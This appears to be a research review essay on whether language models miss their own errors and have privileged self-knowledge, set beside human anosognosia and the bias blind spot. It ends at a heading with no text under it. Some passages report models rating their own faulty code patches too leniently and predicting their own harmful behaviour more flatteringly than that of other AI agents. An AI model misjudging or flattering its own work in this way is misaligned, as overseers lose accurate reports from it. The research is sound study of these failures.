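Across 14 models that do not reason at length before they answer, all released in 2024 or 2025, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The average accuracies show how large the effect is:

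| Questions | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6 percent of internal errors and Qwen3-14B from 0.4 percent. The effect also appears outside maths and in larger models. Four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8 percent on logic puzzles and on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, corrected 99.7 percent of the trivial mistakes in the user's message, so it had the knowledge to correct nearly all of them, but it corrected only 42.7 percent of the same mistakes in its own turn.

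Unlike the patients, the model has the same evidence in both cases and can read it equally well. So a judge can miss an error in its own work without lacking any information about it.

### Why the models carry on

The last column of the table shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after a mistake in the model's turn. The average blind spot fell by 89.3 percent, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

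Tsui attributes this to training data in which people rarely correct themselves. Developers teach a model to hold conversations by training it on example answers, and the people who write or choose those examples prefer polished ones. In most of the collections Tsui examined for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections of answers from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

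To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 samples of such working, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0 percent. More than 98 percent of the samples were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematics. The 76 percent figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the training also made the model worse at external errors in two of the three sets, and lower external accuracy shrinks the blind spot even if nothing else changes. Still, accuracy on internal errors in school maths rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent, which is a real improvement.

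Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on 600,000 reasoning samples recovered from 91.6 percent of internal errors in school maths and 88.9 percent of external ones. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without reasoning, and its average accuracy on internal errors was 89.4 percent with reasoning and 4.5 percent without. Adding "Wait" when reasoning was off raised its accuracy to 79.3 percent. The same model can therefore have a severe blind spot or almost none, depending on how it is run.

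Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Part of the gain might come from a lower threshold for deciding that something is wrong. A lower threshold alone can't explain the results, because the model also has to find the right answer, but a model that rechecked everything would do very well on this test.

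### Naming an error and getting past it

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, June 2026), the closest replication, planted a wrong claim in a model's written reasoning and then asked the model to check its reasoning and name anything that was wrong. In the other conditions, the study first repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in a "memory", and then made the same request. It tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each.

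Relabelling the claim made a significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations, raising the share of errors that the model explicitly named by 23 to 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never named the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but named it 93 percent of the time when it also came from the user. Every condition included a request to check, so the absence of a request can't explain why the models left errors unnamed.

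However, relabelling did not clearly improve the final answers. When the error was only in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B named it in 17 percent of the maths problems but got the right answer in 77 percent. When the claim was in the memory, it named the error in 70 percent and got the right answer in 80 percent. Llama-3.3-70B went from naming no errors to naming 87 percent of them, but its correct answers fell from 70 to 57 percent. The researchers tested eight differences in final answers and found none statistically significant, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

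These models often recalculated the value correctly without saying that the earlier one was wrong, a little like the patients with split awareness. This also helps explain why the results differ from Tsui's, where final answers did get worse. Tsui's models continued their turn, while Chen and colleagues asked theirs to go back over the problem. Once a model does that, whose mistake it was may no longer affect the answer much.

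It is also doubtful that the errors had to look like someone else's. The "memory" label worked best in seven of the 12 combinations and the user's message in only five, and a memory is not obviously another person's. For Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim between plain brackets raised the share of errors named from 17 to 33 percent, and a nonsense label raised it to 30 percent. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised it to only 23 percent, so repetition was not the main cause of the improvement. Chen and colleagues think the models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to pick it out as something separate to reject. This fits their results, but they could not confirm it by examining the model's internal state.

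### Conversational role and authorship

Tsui looked inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for the source of the blind spot. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of each mistake, once with the mistake in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference over many problems. Tsui then used a technique called steering, subtracting this difference while a model processed a mistake in its own turn. This moved the model's activations towards those for a mistake in the user's turn.

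Steering made the models correct more of their internal errors. On school maths, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9 percent to 25.8 percent with moderate steering and 31.4 percent with stronger steering. Random changes of the same size left it below 3 percent, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it almost to zero. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 60.8 percent. Steering with the difference that Tsui had measured on school maths also worked on the other questions, except the trivial ones for Qwen, which had little blind spot there to remove. So the models represent something about whose turn it is, and this affects whether they correct a mistake. But steering did not bring either model up to its accuracy on external errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in the steering direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

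Tsui claims only that conversational role, meaning whose turn the words appear in, makes the difference. This is separate from authorship, since the tested models had written none of the planted mistakes. Moving a mistake from the model's turn to the user's also changes the model's task, because the model has to reply to the user but can leave its own sentence as it is. Tsui's design cannot separate the change in role from the change in task. In one experiment with very strong steering, Llama sometimes printed the marker that opens a new turn before it corrected the mistake, as if it were replying to a user. Part of the effect may therefore come from having a new turn in which to reply, and not from any distinction between self and other.

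A model might still treat planted words as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model claimed authorship of its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and it was about as confident in claiming similar summaries it had not written. Tsui's models may likewise have been unable to tell planted mistakes from their own, but this is a guess that the benchmark does not test.

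To test whether authorship matters, researchers need models to judge work the models actually wrote. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems, then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones as the chance that a good patch is rated higher than a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

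The score was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn. The models had become too generous towards their bad patches in particular, so they were worse at telling good patches from bad as well as more lenient overall. Telling the model that another model had written the patch made only a small difference.

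These results differ from Tsui's, where a mistake's place in the model's own turn was enough to worsen performance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when it judged patches that GPT-5 had written, even if they were in Claude's own turn. It also scored 0.99 on patches it had written itself when it judged them in a new conversation. Its ratings were worse only when it had written the patch and the patch was also in its own turn. One possible reason for the difference is that Khullar and colleagues asked about a particular patch, whereas Tsui's models had to notice a mistake without any prompting. When a model has to answer a direct question about a text, it may not matter whose turn the text is in, unless something about the text also marks it as the model's own work.

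Telling a model who produced something can affect its judgment more when there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate sets of story ingredients on a scale from 1 to 7. They labelled each set either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own. These sets averaged about 4.9 and the others 4.5, regardless of who had actually chosen them. The labels changed how generous the ratings were, but the sets contained no errors, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would also have made the models worse at finding errors.

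Models' preference for their own text is a separate effect, because it involves comparing different texts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for instance, eight models ranked their own medical conversations higher than outside judges did.

### Errors that the models really made

A drawback of planted mistakes is that the model would often not have made them. Tsui therefore collected mistakes that three small models had made in their own answers and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B had recovered from 65.2 percent of the external errors planted in school maths, but it recovered from only 9.9 percent of its own errors in one collection of maths problems.

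The blind spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui kept only mistakes that the models had failed to correct. Accuracy on internal errors is therefore zero by selection, and a model that caught even one external error would have a blind spot of 1. But the results do give a lower bound on activation failure. A model that corrects its own mistake when it is presented as a user's must have had the knowledge to correct it, so the models could have caught at least 4.3 to 10.8 percent of the mistakes.

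The remaining 90 percent or so of mistakes are ambiguous. The model may lack the knowledge to solve the problem, in which case changing the role won't help, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it in either condition. Lack of knowledge probably explains a good part of the remainder, since the models caught somewhat more of their mistakes, 10.5 to 12.5 percent, when Tsui left out the two hardest sources of maths problems. The lower bound also doesn't measure the effect of role alone, because the models got a second chance along with the new role, and Tsui didn't give them a second chance at the same mistakes in their own turn.

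Reasoning models show a similar contrast. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues planted arithmetic mistakes in models' reasoning. Three models based on DeepSeek-R1 reached the wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of school maths problems. The models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6 percent. They did this even on new problems, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

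This recovery almost disappeared when no mistake was planted. The smallest of the three models ended its reasoning with a wrong conclusion in 17.5 percent of the school maths problems. It then gave the right final answer in only about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9 percent of all the problems. The other models recovered from an even smaller share. Again, these mistakes had survived the model's own checking, since a mistake it noticed while reasoning would not have led to a wrong conclusion. Even so, a reasoning model with a small blind spot for planted mistakes may still fail to notice the mistakes it makes on its own.

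Planted mistakes are easier to correct because they interrupt reasoning that would otherwise have gone well, so the model can return to the right path. A natural mistake may come from a misunderstanding that the model also brings to the checking. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (October 2026) reported an experiment in which Qwen3-4B resumed its own failed attempts at competition maths from different points. In the paper's examples, the model often succeeded if it resumed early, but its success rate fell sharply after a certain point and stayed low. Past that point, the model was usually committed to the wrong approach.

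Khullar and colleagues' results are more encouraging. The models that overrated their own bad patches could tell them from good ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, so the overrating was not due to a lack of knowledge. Their task was easier in one way, though, because a model can suspect that a patch is wrong without knowing how to fix it.

### Newer models

Researchers cannot run Tsui's internal condition in its original form on recent Claude models because, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later versions do not accept a prefilled turn. Studies of newer models have mostly addressed the more practical questions of whether a model reviews its work better in a new conversation and whether reviewing its own work helps at all.

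Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The first version of the study found that the model reviewed them better in a new conversation than in the one that had produced them. Song later discarded one set of results because the records could not be verified, and the advantage was no longer significant. On a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, the new conversation scored 28.6 percent and the original one 27.1 percent. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7 percent. The model found slightly more of the errors in the original conversation than in the new one, 28.3 percent against 27.1 percent, but it also raised more false alarms. For a single review, this small study offers little evidence of a third-person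 advantage.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had opposite results when they reviewed their own code. The paper's explanation is that Claude had probably already caught most of the errors it could find while it was writing, whereas GPT-5.5 left more that a review could catch. Claude spent 86 seconds on an average task before any review, and GPT-5.5 spent 39. If this explanation is right, a model that checks its work carefully the first time may look worse at judging itself afterwards, because only the errors that are hardest for it to find are left.

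More reasoning does not always help a model recover from a detected failure. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026), reasoning models reached the right answer after such a failure two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. But on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often.

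## Do language models know anything about themselves that an outsider cannot learn?

A model that overlooks mistakes in its own responses might still know things about itself that nobody else could find out. But a model can say true things about itself without any special knowledge. If it predicts that it will refuse to help with a burglary, it may be relying only on the common knowledge that chat models refuse such requests.

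According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. If both have the same evidence and the first model still predicts itself better, it must have something more to go on. The first model did predict itself better in their experiments, but Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that the advantage was small and appeared only in short tasks.

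The test gives privileged access a measurable meaning, but it doesn't show how a model gets its advantage. The model might have an inner monitor, or it might just have more data about itself to interpret, as Carruthers thinks people do when they hear their own inner speech.

### Temperature and the definition of introspection

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a less likely next word over the most likely one. Raising it makes the text less predictable and sometimes bizarre. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

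They count this as introspection on a deliberately light definition. A model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state is a cause of the description. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer. They do not count a case in which Gemini claimed to have read its poem aloud several times while revising it, because it was most likely imitating what human writers say. They note that their definition suits theories on which people know themselves by using the same abilities they use to understand others. A creature that knew itself only by self-interpretation could therefore introspect in this sense.

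Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report that she has a fever, and the fever is a cause of her report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. On their stricter definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes.

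They repeated the experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or didn't specify which kind. The models nearly always answered that their temperature was high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Models judging another model's sentences did no worse than the models that had written them, and neither group did better than chance.

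So the models were judging the style of the sentence. But temperature is a poor test of self-knowledge in general, because it takes effect only after the network has computed how likely each word is. Its only trace in the network is in the words already chosen, so the model has nothing else to introspect.

An earlier study by three of the same researchers had a fairer target, the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, which the model does compute. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the study compared these probabilities with 21 models' answers to direct questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity between models would explain.

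### Predicting one's own behaviour

Two studies from early 2026 found a first-person advantage in models that had no special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) introduced a set of tasks called Introspect-Bench. In some tasks, a model had to predict the third word of its own reply to a prompt, or which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. It had to answer immediately, so it could not write out the reply first. In others, it had to work out which of several similar questions had led to a given reply, or guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021). However, unlike Binder and colleagues, the researchers did not train the other models on the first model's behaviour, and with that training the other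 models might have caught up.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead. A model would read a short profile of a patient, say whether the patient had heart disease, and explain why. Other models then predicted what it would say about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible, so going from 80 to 86 percent correct would count as 30 percent. The results ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models tested.

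The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. These outside explanations were less useful in all five families. The GPT-5 models' own explanations produced 35.9 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7 percent for the outside ones. For the Gemma 3 models, the difference was only 1.7 percentage points. Most of the models could draw on private reasoning that the outside explainers never saw, which may explain some of their advantage. But the Gemma models don't reason before they answer, so private reasoning can't explain their advantage.

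Even so, a model could have this advantage without examining its own decision. When someone asks why it gave its answer, it may just set out its views about heart disease. Those views also produced the answer, so they predict its next answer better than another model's views would. The model would then be considering the patient rather than itself, much as people do on the transparency view. Its explanations can also be badly wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

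Larger and later studies have mostly found no advantage. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their general tendencies, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user objected. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Across nine tests of behaviour, the researchers measured the correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect:

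| What the models predicted, and from what | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Their own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Their own behaviour, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", from the exact test questions | 0.28 |

The models' answers about themselves also fitted other models almost as well as the model that gave them (0.25 against 0.27). In some of the tests, most of the variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model, so there was plenty for it to know about itself, and similarity between models doesn't explain the result.

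Asking models about themselves did consistently make their answers more flattering. When they had only a description of the situation, their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general removed most of this bias, somewhat as asking about the physiotherapist's opinion made patients with anosognosia more realistic.

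Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might be able to predict its next word but not its tendencies. Its reply to a prompt depends on computations it carries out while reading the prompt, so the relevant information is available to it. But no single conversation contains information about how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

If that is right, we might expect a first-person advantage whenever the question is about a single prompt, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did not find one. They trained models to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change their behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B usually misread a short piece of code when two of its variables were named "max" and "min", but almost never when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on such facts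 about themselves and about each other, and neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise reports no consistent advantage for models explaining their own behaviour, and finds that general ability mattered at least as much. These results may still be compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion, because a model reading the original prompt is not computing its reply to the altered one.

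### Predicting one's own mistakes

The most useful fact a model could have about itself for catching errors is whether its answer is likely to be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer an exam question correctly, given only the question. Its predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same record of Llama's results to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, was right 78.2 percent of the time.

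Neither figure is impressive, since Llama answers about 78 percent of such questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "yes" would do as well. The measure Khullar and colleagues used for patches is more informative. Here it is the chance that a predictor rates a question Llama gets right above one it gets wrong. This was 0.747 for Llama's predictions about itself and 0.753 for Qwen's about Llama. Qwen predicted its own successes a little better than Llama predicted them (0.763 against 0.732), but the researchers found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across the many pairs of models they tested.

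When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen judged it correctly 84.4 percent of the time and Llama 80.7 percent. The researchers attributed the gap to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. An outsider that knows more can therefore judge a model's answers better than the model does, even if there is no defect in how the model judges itself.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons were hiding a real first-person advantage. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these activations whether the model's answer would be right, rather than asking the model. They trained other probes to predict the same thing from a different model's activations on the same question. If a model's internal states contain information about its own success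 that another model's do not, the probe trained on that model's own activations should predict better.

In ordinary samples of questions, a probe that read another model's activations generally predicted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B about as well as one that read their own. The third model compared was Gemma-2-9B, whose own probe had an advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just have been more informative about which questions are hard.

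Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between the models masked the effect. Any two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths questions. Suppose Gemma's activations show perfectly whether Gemma will be right, but contain nothing specific to Llama. A probe that reads them will still be correct about Llama on 80 of every 100 factual questions, because the two models are both right or both wrong on those. Information specific to Llama would make the most difference on the 20 questions the probe gets wrong, but including the other 80 in the score dilutes that difference.

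The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of what it would otherwise have predicted from Gemma's activations. On factual questions, the probe that read a model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. It had no advantage in maths. A shortage of data doesn't explain this result, because although one of the two maths sets had only about 140 to 220 disagreements per pair of models, the other had more than 2,500.

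The researchers describe the factual advantage as about 5 percent, which is the share of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score that it closes. The gain itself is smaller. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a version of the analysis that included a larger model gave average gains of 0.015 to 0.034 for the three main models. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on one set of trivia questions closed 6.8 percent of the gap, which implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, and Gemma's own probe only about 0.53. These scores are averages over all the layers the researchers tested. With the best layer, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.08.

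Testing only on disagreements also handicaps the outside probe. If it has learned to rely on signs that Gemma will succeed, those signs will now mislead it about Llama. This may exaggerate the advantage, but the handicap can arise only if a model's activations carry information about its own success beyond how hard the question is.

The difference between facts and maths makes sense. Whether a model can name the author of an obscure novel depends on what it happened to store during training, and its activations may show whether it is retrieving the answer. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, which other models can assess equally well. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew, as we would expect if it came from retrieval.

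### Concept injection

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about the change. In this method, called concept injection, a researcher finds the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as lightning, and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes a text that doesn't mention the concept. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Someone who could read only the conversation couldn't tell whether a concept had been injected or which one it was.

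*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the model Lindsey tested sometimes noticed something unusual and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, production models never claimed to detect one. But these trials do not rule out the possibility that the injection itself makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say that it had detected a thought, but also more likely to say "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In the terms used for patients, the injection had changed the model's criterion and not its sensitivity.

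Being inclined to say "yes" would not help a model name the right concept. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), one model's top choice was the injected word in 49 of 101 cases, and another's was in 93 of 99. However, the researchers had written the beginning of the answer, which said that the model had detected a thought, so the model only had to supply the word. Adding the pattern for lightning might make a model more likely to say "lightning" even if it had noticed nothing about its own state.

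Models can also be wrong about where a concept came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes injecting concepts into models that process images as well as text. When a model was processing a real image, it often reported the injected concept, but as something visible in the picture instead of as part of its own state.

Concept injection alone also doesn't compare the model with an outsider. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that models can learn to describe certain signals in their own activations, but takes no position on whether models without such training have privileged access. It suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the first model's responses, which is essentially Binder's test.

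### Information that a model has but cannot report

In *Masked by Consensus*, researchers used probes to read information from a model's activations. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it when it talks about itself.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a clear case in which the two differed. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. One character, for instance, might choose washing machines mainly by noise and price. The model had to learn these preferences from examples of choices, because the training never stated them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight each character gave to each feature.

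Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to give reports. Over the same period, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers think this made the information available to the mechanisms that put it into words. In support of this explanation, a smaller model gave much better reports when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. The preferences belonged to characters, so the experiment is not strictly about self-knowledge, but it shows that a model can act on information for some time before it can report it accurately.

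*Did I See It or Think It?* found that pushing a model's activations in a direction associated with reporting can sometimes recover a missing report. The model again named injected concepts correctly when asked one form of the question, but with another form it claimed more often to have detected something and still could not say what.

It may be harder still for a model to use information about its internal states to change them. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) told four models to repeat a sentence 50 times and try to raise a score. The score came from a probe of the model's activations that measured, for example, how positive the sentence appeared to be, but the researchers did not tell the models this. The models shifted in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 tests, but the effects were small and varied a lot between models. The failures are hard to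 interpret because the models also had to work out what the score measured.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable. A model with such access on some tasks may therefore still miss its own mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B's activations predicted its success on factual questions better than other models' activations did, but the model recovered from almost none of the school maths mistakes that Tsui planted in its own turn of the conversation.

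These findings are compatible. The first-person advantage was in recalling facts, whereas the mistakes in Tsui's study were mostly in maths, where a model's own activations gave the researchers no extra information. Tsui had also planted the mistakes, so a signal about whether the model was retrieving an answer successfully might not have applied to them. And a model with information that would reveal an error still has to use it without being asked, which the models Tsui tested often failed to do.

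## How could shared machinery fail only for oneself?

Carruthers holds that people judge themselves and others with a single faculty. That faculty can be sound and still misjudge one particular person if it has poor information about her or if nothing prompts it to examine her. A blind spot specific to oneself can therefore be compatible with his view, even though it looks like evidence against it. Most of the explanations researchers have proposed for the blind spot involve a sound faculty with one of these two problems. They differ over what would remove the blind spot, so experiments can distinguish between them.

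### Different information about oneself

When a woman decides to raise her arm, her brain predicts the movement and compares the prediction with the signals that come back from the arm. A mismatch tells her that something is wrong. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients with anosognosia no longer form the intention to move the paralysed arm, so they expect no movement and a still arm doesn't surprise them. A rival theory holds that they do intend to move, and that they take the predicted movement for a real one. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) describes research that supports the rival theory by linking denial of paralysis to damage in brain areas that programme movements. The researchers suggested that some surviving activity in those areas gives patients the false belief that they can move. This would explain why some patients insist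 that they have just raised the arm, which a lack of surprise alone would not explain.

Muscle recordings have given mixed results. The chest muscles receive signals from both halves of the brain, so they should tighten when someone tries to move a paralysed left arm. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues cite one patient whose chest muscles did not tighten, as Heilman would predict, and another whose muscles responded normally when the patient imagined two-handed actions. With one patient on each side, the most likely explanation is that different patients have different faults.

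On both theories, the patient is misled by signals that she gets only about her own body. She judges another patient's arm just by looking at it, so she could use the same undamaged faculty of judgement for both of them and still be right about him and wrong about herself. Neither theory easily explains why two women told Ramachandran that someone else's motionless arm was moving, since their brains had sent no command to that arm.

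Vocat and colleagues also followed 58 patients with a stroke in the right half of the brain and a weak or paralysed left arm. D'Imperio cites this study and gives the share of patients with anosognosia in the first three days as 38 percent, but Vocat and colleagues report 32 percent. In those first days, the best predictor of anosognosia was loss of the sense of where one's limbs are. A week later, neglect of the left side of space and general disorientation predicted it better. Patients' awareness of their paralysis was unrelated to how well they predicted their performance on tasks that did not involve movement, which supports the idea that they have poor information about the arm and not a general inability to judge themselves.

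Poor information cannot be the whole explanation, however. Some patients have no feeling in their paralysed arm but still know it is paralysed. Most patients with both anosognosia and neglect still deny the weakness when they are shown the paralysed arm on the side they don't neglect, even though they then have the same visual evidence about it as they would have about anyone else's arm.

Patients with anosognosia might still trust the movement they predict more than their eyes. An examiner could test this by asking a patient to watch her motionless arm twice, once after trying to raise it and once after being told that the examiner would raise it. If she mistakes her prediction for a movement, she should report movement only when she has tried to move. No other explanation of anosognosia predicts this difference.

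Healthy people have a milder blind spot, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. They rate themselves as less prone than others to common biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, argues that people look for bias in their own thoughts and motives when they judge themselves, but in behaviour when they judge others. Since most biases work unconsciously, people find no sign of them in their own thoughts and conclude that they are unbiased.

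Pronin and Kugler tested this by giving people a supposed test of social intelligence and telling all of them that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and said how much their poor score might have biased their rating. Observers who saw the score and the rating also judged how much the score had biased the rating. The more harshly someone had rated the test, the more biased observers thought they were (a correlation of 0.48). Harsh test-takers saw themselves as only slightly more biased than lenient ones did (0.17). In a second experiment, people compared themselves with the average person on various traits. How highly they rated themselves correlated at 0.34 with the bias observers saw in them, and at 0.09 with the bias they saw in themselves. Only about 30 people judged themselves in each experiment, so neither difference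 is decisive alone, but both are in the same direction.

Half of the observers had also heard the test-takers' thoughts, yet they saw just as much bias as the other observers did. Distrust probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers asked a new group of observers about the same reports, most accepted them as genuine. The test-takers also knew how harsh they had been. So these observers and the test-takers had much the same information, and differed mainly in what they counted as evidence. In another experiment that supports this, Pronin and Kugler asked students what it would mean to be biased at roulette after the ball had landed on red four times in a row. The students could choose a definition based on a thought, that black must be due, or one based on an act, placing a large bet on black. When the question was about "you", 68 percent chose the thought, compared with only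 42 percent when it was about someone called Linda.

If Pronin is right, people should admit to a bias that they can feel. She and her colleagues asked students at a selective American university about a plan to deduct 20 percent from the admission scores of applicants from the Northeast. The plan irritated students from the Northeast, who took their irritation as a sign of bias. But those who had heard the experimenter mention that the questionnaire's purple paper annoyed people didn't see themselves as especially biased, since they could blame the paper. The effect was only just statistically significant.

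The bias blind spot is well established. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the original studies with 969 people and found a difference of about one standard deviation between ratings of oneself and of others. The original research had found no such difference for failings that people can notice in themselves, such as putting things off. The replication did find one, about a third as large. This fits Pronin's explanation only partly, because the blind spot was smaller for these failings but did not disappear.

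In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues found still weaker support. They asked 404 people how much they had relied on behaviour and on introspection in making their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. People reported relying more on behaviour than on introspection even when they judged themselves (4.67 against 4.38), and the difference was only slightly larger when they judged others (4.80 against 4.35). To trust these figures, we have to assume that people know how they reach their judgements, which Nisbett and Wilson gave good reasons to doubt. Pronin and Kugler's correlations don't depend on that assumption.

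Mandel and colleagues prefer a more deflationary explanation based on the questionnaires' wording. Participants who read that people have a bias have more or less learned how to rate the average person, but have learned nothing about themselves. Consistent with this, self-ratings varied more than ratings of others. The wording probably does inflate the blind spot in questionnaires, but it doesn't explain why observers noticed how harsh a particular test-taker had been while the test-taker ignored it.

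### A check that repeats the mistake

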